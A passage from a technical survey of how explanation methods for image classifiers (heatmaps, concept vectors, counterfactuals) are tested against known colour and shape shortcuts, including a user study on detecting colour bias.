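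The black backgrounds may have raised the scores of several methods that did well. These methods, like Integrated Gradients, can automatically give black pixels no importance, an advantage the four that did badly lack. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even for simple rules.

Colour is never the cue in SMERF, but its complex rules resemble the mixed bar classifier, which uses colour only for bars of medium length. The cue this classifier uses therefore changes from image to image, and SMERF suggests that heatmaps show such changes poorly even when the cues are in different parts of the image.

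### When edge detectors do as well

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a harsher test. It hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks in greyscale images with noisy backgrounds. It scored sixteen explanation methods on three types of classifier, along with four blind maps: random numbers, the image itself, and the output of two edge detectors. In a task where the shapes could appear anywhere and at any of four rotations, a simple edge detector had a better earth mover's score than nearly all of the explanation methods when the background was smooth, blotchy noise. The same happened in a task where the label depended on whether the two shapes were both bright, both dark, or one of each.

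The result depends on the score. By rank share, which the paper calls precision, most methods beat the blind maps at finding the most important pixels in most settings. However, many heatmaps also spread importance over distant parts of the image. Even a flat map gets a high earth mover's score, which limits how much higher a good method can score.

Some of that spread may be correct. In smooth noise, a background pixel resembles its neighbours, so a network can use it to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor. It doesn't predict the label by itself, but it helps the classifier use the pixels that do. Clark and colleagues count importance on suppressors as an error because they want explanations to identify features statistically linked to the label. But a faithful heatmap should highlight every pixel the network uses, including suppressors.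 The same conflict would arise for coloured bars under lamps of different tints. A classifier that relies on red would benefit from using the background to estimate the lamp's tint. If it did, a faithful heatmap would include the background.

They concede that their answer key may be too strict in another way, because a network could recognise a shape by its outline alone. Both of their scores are meant to penalise missed pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones.

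### Tests in which the cue is a colour

A few tests make colour, or something close to it, the cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, went furthest in establishing what the classifier uses. They set all the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it would classify each image by the most common colour among its patches. Part of the network outputs 1 for a pixel only if its red, green and blue values all match a colour on a fixed list, and later layers count the matches. Every pixel of the winning colour counts towards the answer, and pixels of the other listed colours count against it. The team set the weights by hand because training does not guarantee which parts of an image a network will use. One network they trained reached 100% accuracy using only the relevant objects at the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre.

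The test combines the mass share with a measure of how fully the heatmap covers the relevant pixels, and the pass mark is 0.5. DeepSHAP passed only when the team ignored the signs of its scores. It found the coloured patches, but it gave both positive and negative scores to pixels that all had the same effect. This is a serious failure for a user who wants to know whether red counted for or against an answer.

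Other results depended on the settings. LIME passed with one image segmentation program and failed with another. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion failed when the reference was black and passed when it was the true background, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). Grad-CAM passed for evidence in favour of the answer, the only kind it can show, although the team blurred the answer key to allow for its coarse maps.

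Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, wanted an answer key that also states how important each pixel is. Their AIXI-Color dataset contains 52,000 images of circles, each with one of three brightness levels, which serve as the "colours". In one version, the network has to predict the sum

0.55 × *n*₁ + 0.27 × *n*₂ + 0.18 × *n*₃

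where each *n* is the number of circles at one level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pixel in a circle of the first level should therefore get about twice the importance of a pixel in a circle of the second. They compared this key with heatmaps from a version of LIME that tried every combination of covered circles. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst, the earth mover's distance for trained networks was between 0.08 and 0.09 on AIXI-Color. With the fewest combinations, it had been between 0.29 and 0.56.

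This shows that the key and LIME agree, but it doesn't show that either is right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose LIME partly because it is widely used, and both LIME and the key treat each circle as a unit. The circles also never overlap. Covering one removes both its shape and its brightness, so the test can't separate shape from brightness any better than a test with bars can.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made a colour change the only possible cue in real photographs. They collected 1,200 pictures of each of several bird species and set up tasks with pairs that are easy to confuse. They replaced each label with the result of a coin toss, so that nothing about the birds could predict it. Then they altered every image with a positive label by a hue shift, a change of brightness, blurring, pixel noise or a watermark.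 A network that ignores the alteration can't be expected to get more than 50% of new images right. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%, so they must have used the alteration.

Nearly all the importance should then lie in the altered region. No method achieved this consistently, and some alterations were harder to detect than others. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. A flat map, which gives every pixel equal importance, would have scored 40% on the same images, so SHAP scored less than twice as high as an uninformative map.

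Zhou and colleagues mark a region as relevant even in images without the alteration, because a missing hue shift is as informative to the network as a visible one. Builders of colour tests should do the same, since in a dataset of red and green bars the absence of red is as useful a cue as the presence of green.

Their design also shows that a heatmap can identify a colour shortcut when random labels have ruled out every other cue, because the highlighted location is then enough to identify the factor. A user with an ordinary classifier hasn't ruled out any cues, so a highlighted bird could mean that the classifier used its colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers.

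### Training a classifier on its own heatmaps

If heatmaps show what a classifier uses, penalising bad heatmaps during training should make it use better evidence. This is the idea behind explanation-guided training, which adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The number λ sets the strength of the guidance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the idea on three kinds of shortcut, one of which was a colour.

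Each image showed a grey picture of clothing from one of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, pasted onto a small photograph at a random size, angle and position. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same link between shortcut and class as the training images. In the other, the shortcut was random and matched the class 10% of the time. As the link in training grew stronger, unguided networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, and the drop on the second was steepest for the square and the tint.

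Because the program pasted the clothes in, it knew exactly which pixels belonged to them. The team used these object masks for four kinds of guidance:

- Invariance penalises importance outside the object.
- Alignment rewards heatmaps that resemble the mask.
- Sufficiency also trains the network on copies that show only the object, on a plain background.
- Uncertainty trains the network to be undecided when something covers the object.

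Invariance and Alignment constrain the heatmap, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the network sees. Constraining the heatmaps raised the share of their mass on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, mostly through Sufficiency, and improved the heatmaps less. These gains are probably overstated, because for each kind of guidance the team reported results at the λ that gave the best accuracy on images with a random shortcut.

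They also measured reliance directly by testing the networks on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. Sufficiency clearly shifted networks towards the object when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. The shifts were weaker and less reliable for the tint.

The tint is hard to remove because it also covers the object. Cutting out a shirt and placing it on a plain background removes the corner square but not the shirt's tint. Penalising importance outside the object can also fail, because a network can detect the tint from the shirt alone. All the importance then lies on the shirt, so the penalty is zero and the network can keep using the shortcut. Relative to Sufficiency, Invariance and Alignment did somewhat better on tints than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were small and inconsistent. With a generator, redrawing the training objects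 in random tints would be simpler.

The improvement in the heatmaps also depended partly on the explanation method. The guidance used gradient heatmaps, and the gains carried over to the closely related SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by covering parts of the image, improved less. If the networks had switched to using the object, all six methods should have shown it.

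Dembinsky and colleagues then tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with an average value, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. If a heatmap is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. When the link with the corner square was strong, combining all four kinds of guidance improved accuracy, reliance on the object and the mass share, but faithfulness fell for every method's heatmaps. The team interprets this as the guidance shifting the heatmaps towards the object more than it shifted the network's reliance on it.

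That seems plausible, but this kind of test has its own problem with colours. AttributionLab includes a version of the hand-made network that responds unpredictably to any colour not on its list, as a trained network might. Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by how well they matched the known answer, and again by three tests that insert, remove or alter pixels. The table gives the correlation between the rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

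| Test | Unlisted colours have no effect | Unlisted colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the disturbance, the ranking from the insertion test was almost unrelated to the correct one. Replacing pixels is even less informative when a tint covers the whole image. After half of the pixels are replaced, the other half still show the tint, so the order of replacement may hardly matter.

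Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, report a more favourable result on Colored MNIST, which consists of red and green digits. They train one network to recognise the label and another to recognise the colour, and penalise the first for having Grad-CAM maps similar to those of the second. With one version of the penalty, accuracy on the shifted images was 69.0% on average and 67.6% for the worst pairing of label and colour, compared with 33.0% and 25.1% for ordinary training.

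Most of this gain may come from balanced sampling rather than the heatmaps. The method draws every pairing of label and colour equally often during training, which alone makes colour useless as a cue. With random sampling instead, the same version's worst-pairing accuracy on validation images fell from 66.4% to 5.4%. GroupDRO, a rival method with the same balanced sampling but no heatmaps, reached 63.8% on the shifted images. The heatmap penalty therefore accounts for at most a few points, and even those are uncertain with three runs per method. Testing ordinary training with balanced sampling would settle the question, but the paper pairs ordinary training only with random sampling.

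Medina and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with shared pixels in another experiment, on celebrity photographs. The label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, and both networks inevitably used the hair. The strict pixel-by-pixel penalty that worked well on the digits did slightly worse than a more tolerant penalty, and the tolerant penalty only matched GroupDRO.

### Heatmaps on shifted colours

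Dembinsky and colleagues scored their heatmaps on images with the same shortcut link as in training. They also checked images with a random link and saw no meaningful difference. For tints, this amounts to a test under correlation shift, and the result is to be expected because a heatmap for the predicted class depends only on the image and the network. If green shirts appear in 1% of training images and 10% of test images, the heatmap of any particular green shirt stays the same, and only the average over the dataset can change.

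A shift to a new palette is a harder test because each palette needs its own answer key and its own blind maps. For instance, an edge detector that works on brightness will respond more weakly to blue bars on black than to yellow ones, so a drop in an explanation method's score may be due to the lower contrast.

Masking is even harder to interpret on unfamiliar colours than on familiar ones, because a grey square on a purple bar gives the network two unfamiliar colours at once. Repainting the square in another colour from the same palette would at least remove the grey.

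### Arguments in defence of heatmaps

Many bad results may come from bad settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers look for better settings of existing methods before inventing new ones, and their results for LIME and Integrated Gradients support this. The improvement in Integrated Gradients is less impressive than it looks, though, because the method can't be penalised for highlighting the background when the reference matches it. Photographs usually have no single background colour to use as the reference. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their hand-made network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

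One can also argue that a heatmap is only meant to show where the evidence is, and that it often does this well when the cue has its own location, as in SMERF's simple rules. Dembinsky and colleagues note that heatmaps of their unguided networks could be highly faithful because they pointed to the corner square. They also do not reject explanation-guided training in general. They mention work on cracks in materials, where the guidance came from the physical stress around the crack's tip instead of from an outline of what a person would look at.

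This defence leaves the main question unanswered for colour, since the location is rarely in doubt. But Integrated Gradients can measure the effect of colour if the reference is a copy of the same bar in another colour. The method's pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the reference. If the image is a long red bar and the reference is the same bar in green, the total is the effect of that colour change on the output. It is zero for a classifier that uses only length and large for one that uses only colour.

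This requires a generator or a reliable way of recolouring the object. The total of the pixel scores also adds no information, because it equals the result of the intervention that swaps red for green. The heatmap adds only which part of the bar the network uses to detect the colour, and even that is uncertain. Halfway between green and red, the fading bar is dark yellow, a colour that may be absent from the training images. The total depends only on the two end points, so it stays correct, but the scores of individual pixels depend on how the network responds to yellow.

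## Scoring concept and counterfactual explanations

A heatmap can't show whether a model used a bar's colour or its length. A concept explanation identifies a factor and a counterfactual changes one, so researchers who have the image generator can check both kinds of explanation against the factor values instead of a region of pixels.

### Fitting and scoring a concept vector

TCAV, the standard concept method, trains a linear classifier to separate a network's intermediate values for red images from those for random ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, write this classifier as *a* · *v* + *b*, where *a* stands for the intermediate values and the weights *v* are the concept vector for "red". For the class "long", TCAV then calculates a slope for each long bar:

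*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *h* is the rest of the network, from this layer to the score for "long". The TCAV score is the share of long bars with a positive *S*, so it keeps only the sign of each slope. If a step towards red raises the score for "long" slightly in every image, red gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. A concept with a large positive effect in 80% of images and a slightly negative one in the rest gets 0.8. A test can therefore check whether TCAV picks the right factors and direction, but not whether it gets the size of an effect right. Discarding the size of each slope may have contributed to TCAV's error on BARS, where colour got the maximum score even though the network ignored it.

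### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements to test concept vectors. Each image contains several small objects, and the generator sets each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture offset and position. A typical class is "contains a striped triangle", which requires a network to find stripes and a triangular shape in the same object. Drawing an image takes 0.004 seconds, so the team could make a new dataset for each question.

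They trained networks on three versions that differ only in how red and triangles go together:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, triangles are the only red objects, but they also come in other colours.
- In E3, all triangles are red and nothing else is.

The team compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was not positive in E1 and slightly positive in E2. In E3, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept. Vectors for different colours often had negative similarity, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

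In E1, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangle". In E2, red also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle and so probably didn't use red.

The perfect result shows that the network recognises striped triangles in other colours, but not that it ignores red. Every red object in E2 is a triangle, so a network could treat red as a sign of a triangle without making any errors. Showing it striped red squares would settle whether it does. If it calls them striped triangles, the high score for red was correct.

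The position of objects in the example images also matters. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors fitted to stripes on the left scored highly, while vectors fitted to stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. An ordinary "stripes" vector, fitted to objects anywhere in the image, also scored highly, and its score did not reveal that position mattered. So if all the example images for "red" show a bar in the centre, the vector may represent "red in the centre".

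The choice of layer can reverse the direction of a concept's measured influence. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the linear classifiers detected crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all layers agree on the direction). The average on Elements was 0.84, but 23% of concept-class pairs scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors at several layers and checking the similarities between related concepts before trusting any score.

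### Editing a picture until the answer changes

Most counterfactual methods for images need a learned image model. One part, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a code, and another part, the decoder, draws a picture from a code. The method starts with the code of the original picture and adjusts it step by step to reduce

classification loss + λ × distance from the original picture

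The first term is small when the classifier gives the requested answer, and λ controls how strongly the method avoids other changes. Adjusting the pixels directly would be simpler but tends to produce faint noise that changes the answer without showing a person anything meaningful.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this search with a second approach, which trains the image model on pictures together with the classifier's answers and then requests the same picture with a different answer. This avoids a search that can get stuck, but each new classifier needs its own image model. It can also mislead shortcut tests. If 90% of the long training bars are red, the image model may well turn a short green bar into a long red one, even for a classifier that ignores colour.

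To score an edit, the researcher measures the factors before and after. Suppose a green bar of 22 pixels becomes a red bar of 26 pixels, and the model's output changes from "short" to "long". The generator can redraw the original with only one of these changes, so the researcher can test each change without judging how the picture looks. If the output for a red bar of 22 pixels is "long", the colour change was enough. If the output for a green bar of 26 pixels is "long", the change in length was enough.

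### Recovering a known rule

Vlassopoulos and colleagues used their artificial flowers to test a method that describes the part of a classifier's decision boundary nearest to a given flower. The method takes the 1,000 closest training flowers from the other class, moves from the original flower's code towards each of theirs, and notes where the classifier's answer changes. It then generates 500 more flowers around the nearest of these points, records the classifier's answers, and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's weights for colour, petal length and the other factors are the explanation.

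Two planes define the classes, so a correct explanation should have weights proportional to the coefficients of one of them. For 50 flowers, the average cosine similarity with the better-matching plane was 0.925, compared with 0.719 for an adapted version of LIME and 0.640 for CEM-MAF, a method that searches for an altered flower.

After adjusting for how much each factor varies, an explanation that includes only colour has a similarity of 0.70 with the first plane. The two rival methods therefore did about as well as this baseline, which leaves out both petal factors.

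Taking the better match is lenient, because the explanation may match the wrong plane. The three averages fall to 0.858, 0.570 and 0.458 when measured against the closest plane. But this is sometimes too strict, because crossing the closest plane doesn't always change the class. For example, a flower that fails both conditions for class A has to cross both planes to enter it. A better answer key would use the generator to find which changes alter the classifier's prediction.

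Vlassopoulos and colleagues also ran the experiment without images, giving their method the factor values and the true class rule. The similarity rose to 0.998, so most of the error in the main experiment probably came from the image model, the classifier or the conversion of codes into factors.

A picture can have two correct counterfactuals. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 3D Shapes to output "yes" if the object is red or the floor is cyan. If a picture has neither, making the object red or the floor cyan changes the output. Their image model has a separate control for each cause. During training, another network compares pictures before and after an edit and predicts which control made the change. A wrong prediction increases the image model's loss.

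| Method | Classifier's accuracy on edited images | Accuracy in telling the two controls apart |
|---|---|---|
| DISSECT | 98.7% | 100% |
| EPE-mod, an earlier method with a second control added | 99.7% | 45.3% |
| βTCVAE-mod, an image model designed to separate factors | 50.0% | 100% |

EPE-mod nearly always produced the intended answer, but both of its controls made the same change, so it missed one of the causes. The controls of βTCVAE-mod were easy to tell apart but never produced a "yes". A test that reported only one of these measures would have given a perfect or near-perfect score to a method that failed.

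Neither column uses the factor values. In example images from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, one of DISSECT's controls turns the floor cyan and the other turns the object red. Measuring both hues in every edited image would turn this observation into a score.

Counterfactuals that change the answer from "yes" to "no" need a different ground truth. If a red object stands on a cyan floor, both colours have to change, so a score that rewards changing as few factors as possible would penalise the correct explanation.

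### A shortcut in the background

In the Square dataset, the brightness of the square is the intended cue and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. The classifier learned the shortcut, helped by the fact that the background covers more pixels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* compares three existing methods with a new one, SCE:

| Method | Answer changed | Change also works on a copy of the classifier | Background changed, relative to target | Errors removed by retraining |
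|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

The copy in the third column is a network trained from different starting weights to imitate the classifier. If an edit works on the original but not on the copy, it probably exploits a quirk of the original's weights. The fourth column divides how often the edits changed the background by how often the background should be the dominant factor, so the result can exceed 100%. For the last column, a simulated user who knows the right answers turns the edited images into new training data. The column gives the percentage by which retraining reduces errors on unbiased test images.

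The third and fourth columns include only edits that changed the answer, so ACE's 100% is based on just 3.4% of its attempts. ACE also had the best sparsity score, 99.5%, because its few successful edits each changed almost only one factor. That factor was often not the background, so high sparsity is not evidence of faithfulness.

The older methods did badly partly because of how they searched for counterfactuals. A classifier's score can stay almost flat over a wide range of images, so small changes to an image give little indication of which direction to search. SCE therefore searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier and checks the original classifier's prediction during the search. Without the smoothing, SCE changed the prediction for only 2% of images, so a failed search is weak evidence that a classifier is insensitive to a factor.

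### Stroke thickness, fonts and unfamiliar letters

Cao and colleagues tested LeapFactual on the measured factors of Morpho-MNIST. Their method removes some of the information about the current digit from the code, then adds information about the requested digit. It repeats this in small steps until the classifier's answer changes. An optional extra stage continues past that point to make the digit more typical.

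| Method | Requested answer reached | Average change in stroke length | Average change in thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through codes | 82.8% | 24.7% | 17.2% |
| Image model trained on the classifier's answers | 94.2% | 30.0% | 8.6% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 21.3% | 8.1% |
| LeapFactual with the extra stage | 99.1% | 27.3% | 9.0% |

The change in thickness is a more useful measure than the change in length. A 1 can't become an 8 without a longer stroke, so some change in length is correct, but the table doesn't show how much. Thickness has little to do with which digit it is, so the ideal change is close to zero. The paper also reports a 250% change in slant for LeapFactual, but an upright digit has a slant near zero, so dividing by it gives a large percentage even for a small tilt.

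Cao and colleagues measured each change from the image model's copy of the digit instead of from the original, so the table would not show whether the copy already had thicker strokes. The extra stage could also be a disadvantage in a test for shortcuts, because it adds whatever is typical of the images that the classifier assigns the requested answer. In a biased set of bars, this may include the colour red.

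*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiVE, a method designed to find shortcuts. If a smile detector calls a face unsmiling, adding a smile will change its answer but reveal nothing surprising. DiVE therefore makes several explanations of each image and restricts them to different parts of the latent code, so that some can't use the parts with the most influence on the classifier and have to change its answer in another way. This assumes that the most influential parts represent the intended task. If a classifier relies mainly on colour, these restricted explanations would be the ones that leave colour out, so a tester should look at the whole set.

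The team also tested DiVE on characters that its image model had never seen. They generated 100,000 black-and-white Synbols images and trained the image model on 32 characters. They then explained a classifier of 16 other characters, each paired with its own group of fonts, which the classifier could use as a shortcut. An explanation succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer but a reference network still recognised the original character.

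Rodríguez and colleagues present these results only as a plot. DiVE still found successful explanations for the unfamiliar characters, and it outperformed an older method, xGEM+. For a classifier that judges whether celebrities look young, they report that 51% of the explanations from DiVE's best version changed the classifier's answer without changing apparent age, compared with 19% for xGEM+.

Seven of the 16 characters were accented letters such as ì and ô, and the image model had seen their base letters and accents in other pairings, so these seven are held-out combinations more than new shapes. The result is also weak evidence about new colours, because a decoder that can build an unfamiliar letter from familiar strokes still can't make purple by mixing red and green light.

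### How often the methods fail altogether

Many comparisons of counterfactual methods request only one alternative class for each image. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) requested every possible one. It tested five methods on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using nine networks in all. On the digits, the share of successful requests ranged from 27% for PIECE to 69% for C-Min-Edit. On the photographs, PIECE succeeded in 75% of cases and C-Min-Edit in 99%. The failures came from time limits, restricted searches and software problems.

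Oddly, the simpler images were harder to edit. One possible reason is that the photograph classifiers were less accurate than the digit classifiers (58 to 84%, compared with about 95 to 99%), and a less certain classifier's predictions may be easier to change.

The measures of realism gave conflicting results. On the digits, the counterfactual method alibi-Proto-CF did best on a measure that compares how well image models for the old and new classes can reproduce the edited picture. But it did worst on Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring pixels are similar. In one example, it turned a 7 into a 3 but left a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and Moran's I fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

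Neither dataset has programmed factors, so Kareem and colleagues couldn't check whether the edits changed the right ones. A generator also makes realism easier to define. The researcher can search for the factor values that best reproduce the edited image, and any remaining difference, such as a checkerboard pattern, is something the generator could not have produced.

### When the explanation tool has not seen the colour

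None of these experiments tested a new palette, where the explanation can fail even though the classifier is sound. The coloured bars show how.

If an image model is trained only on red and green bars, its training images contain no blue light. Colours can be written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, so that red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and a typical purple is (0.5, 0, 1). The squared distance from purple to red is 0.5² + 0² + 1² = 1.25, and from purple to green it is 0.5² + 1² + 1² = 2.25. If the decoder can draw only its two training colours and is optimised to keep pixel errors small, it will redraw purple bars as red. Pure blue is equally far from both, so its replacement depends on incidental details of training. A decoder that can blend red and green would turn purple into a rusty orange.

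Three classifiers each receive an image of a purple bar 20 pixels long. The first always uses length. The second uses only colour and treats purple like red. The third uses colour for red and green bars but length for bars of unfamiliar colours.

| Classifier | Answer for the purple bar | Answer for the red copy | Edit that follows | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always length | short | short | lengthened to 26 pixels | colour and length |
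| Always colour | long | long | repainted green | colour |
| Length for unfamiliar colours | short | long | none needed | colour |

In the first row, the classifier is sound, but the explanation shows a short purple bar turning into a longer red one, so a user would reasonably conclude that colour matters. In the second row, the explanation shows the right factor, although the image model produced part of the colour change. In the third row, the classifier used length for the purple bar, but copying the bar changed the classifier's answer before the search began, so the explanation is correct for a red bar but wrong for the purple one.

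Measuring the edit from the red copy, as Cao and colleagues do with digits, corrects the first row because only the length changes after that point. It doesn't help in the third row, where the copy and the original get different answers for different reasons.

A concept vector can fail in a similar way. If a layer stores only the amounts of red, green and blue light, fitting "red" with red bars as examples and green bars as the random images gives a vector proportional to (1, −1, 0). Blue gets no weight because it is zero in every image. A purple bar then lies on the red side of the dividing plane, and a tool that uses the plane to list the concepts in a picture will report red. The slope towards "red" may also be zero even when blue light disturbs the classifier on purple bars, which would make colour appear not to matter.

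### Rebuilding the image as a check

A researcher can detect most of these failures by running the image model without asking it to change anything:

1. Encode the test image and decode it again.
2. Compare the hue, rotation, thickness and length of the copy with the original values.
3. Compare the classifier's output for the copy with its output for the original.
4. Repeat this for the old palette, and use the errors there to decide how much difference is acceptable.

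Both comparisons are necessary. In the first row of the table, the classifier's answer stays the same, and only the hue reveals the problem. The output comparison is needed because a tiny change in a factor can change the output near the cut-off. If the image model makes every bar one pixel longer, the error might pass the factor comparison, yet one bar in thirty changes from "short" to "long".

The hue of a bar can be measured directly from its pixels, but a network that estimates length has to be trained on both palettes, or it may have the same fault as the image model.

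Vlassopoulos and colleagues used part of this check. On flowers with familiar colours, the classifier gave the same answer for the copy as for the original in 90% of cases, up from 74% with ordinary training of the image model. To achieve this, they measured the average change in the classifier's output throughout training and kept the version of the image model with the smallest change. They then generated explanations only for flowers that passed.

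Leaving out the failures is reasonable when comparing methods that share an image model, but it can hide a colour problem. If 40% of purple bars pass and 90% of the explanations for those that pass are right, the tool gives a valid explanation for 36% of purple bars. Researchers should report the pass rate for each palette alongside the score.

An image model can pass the check and still make a bad edit. For example, it might copy a short purple bar correctly but turn it red while lengthening it, if most of the long bars in its training data were red. Evaluators therefore have to measure the factors again after the edit.

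With a generator, the best remedy is to train it on bars of every hue, with colour and length independent. The classifier is still trained only on red and green bars, so the new palette remains unfamiliar to it. DiVE's results on unfamiliar characters support training the generator and the classifier on different images. For a concept vector, the equivalent is to count how many blue and purple bars the linear classifier labels red, then refit that classifier with those bars among the random images.

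## Testing whether people can find a colour bias

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still mislead its reader about the classifier, which only an experiment with people can reveal. Schuessler and colleagues designed the Two4Two animals for such experiments, and Sixt and colleagues used them to compare two kinds of explanation with a plain display of the classifier's answers.

### Building the study

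Because the animals are invented, participants have no prior knowledge of them, and anyone can learn to tell the two species apart in a few minutes. Medical images mean little to anyone but doctors, who are hard to recruit.

The bias has to be hard to see in the raw images, or an explanation has nothing to add. Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a grid of 150 images sorted by the classifier's score. 83% of the participants recognised that the classifier used the position of the legs, but only 43% found the colour bias. Sixt and colleagues changed the dataset and repeated the check with 50 people, keeping the responses of 43. Of those 43, 86% identified the legs and 49% the colour.

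The choice of question matters too. Asking people to match pictures to a concept shows only that they understood the pictures. Asking them to predict the classifier's next answer is so difficult that most do badly. Sixt and colleagues also considered asking whether the classifier was fit for use, but in their pilot studies people approved it even when they knew it was biased. They settled on asking whether each of five features was relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. Leg position, animal colour and block shape were relevant, while background colour and posture were not.

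Each participant saw one of three displays, all with 50 images:

- The baseline was a grid with five columns, from "very certain" of one species through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other.
- The counterfactual display had ten rows, each with five versions of one animal that changed gradually from one species to the other.
- The concept display had rows of example images with highlighted regions. A program had found these concepts automatically, so they had no names.

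Participants watched three short tutorial videos and answered questions about them. Anyone who failed the same test twice had to leave. The biases in the videos differed from those in the study, so the videos didn't give away the answers. Each correct judgement in the study earned a £0.40 bonus.

Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. They expected counterfactuals to beat the grid and concepts to do worse. With three groups and five factors, they could easily have found a comparison that looked significant by chance if they had chosen their comparisons afterwards. They estimate that repeating their studies would cost about £2,500 and testing one new method against the grid about £1,400.

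### What the participants concluded

The automatic rules excluded 145 people, and the team recruited replacements until 240 had finished. Two annotators then read participants' written reasons for their answers. They removed 48 people who had copied and pasted their answers or had badly misunderstood the task, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Display | People kept | All factors | Legs | Animal colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
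|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44), but counterfactuals could still be better. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, a study of this size can't rule out a true advantage of up to ten points.

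Counterfactuals did significantly better for the legs and for animal colour, and significantly worse for the background. The team did not preregister these single-factor comparisons, though it corrected for the number of tests. The result for animal colour (p = 0.033) is therefore promising but needs repeating.

Some of the improvement on colour may come from participants being more willing to call any colour relevant. The background was irrelevant, yet 21% of the counterfactual group called it relevant, compared with 4% of the grid group. Posture was also irrelevant, and the two groups made about the same number of errors on it. Everyone in this study judged the same biased classifier. Adding a second classifier that ignores animal colour would help test whether participants were too willing to call colour relevant, because doing so for that classifier would be a false alarm.

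The annotators also manually excluded uneven numbers of people, removing 9 from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If people write confused answers because a display is confusing, excluding them raises the scores of the more confusing displays. This hardly matters for the concept display because it did so badly, but the 84.5% for counterfactuals may be slightly too high.

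### Why the concepts did worse than guessing

Random answers would have scored 50%, so the concept display misled people. After seeing it, 81% called the background relevant and only 32% called animal colour relevant.

Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant would have expected it to mark only the legs and the nearest part of the spine, but it highlighted at least the whole animal in every image. Another noticed that some rows highlighted the animal without the background, which could have been because of the animal's colour, shape or rotation. Heatmaps have the same ambiguity when two factors occupy the same pixels.

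The concepts were also poor explanations, since each accounted for only 4 to 12% of the variation in the classifier's output (correlations of 0.21 to 0.34). The result is therefore weak evidence about TCAV, where the analyst chooses and names the concepts.

By making explanations by hand, researchers can tell whether an explanation is bad or people are misreading a good one. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) did this with 33 participants and no actual AI, so the researchers could control exactly how well the concept images matched the classified image. *When more precision is worse* (2026) varied four features of the concept images independently, including the background, and asked people to rate the AI's performance from 0 to 100. A similar test with Two4Two could show people a perfect set of concept images for colour and measure how many people understood them.

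### A cue that doesn't hold in every image

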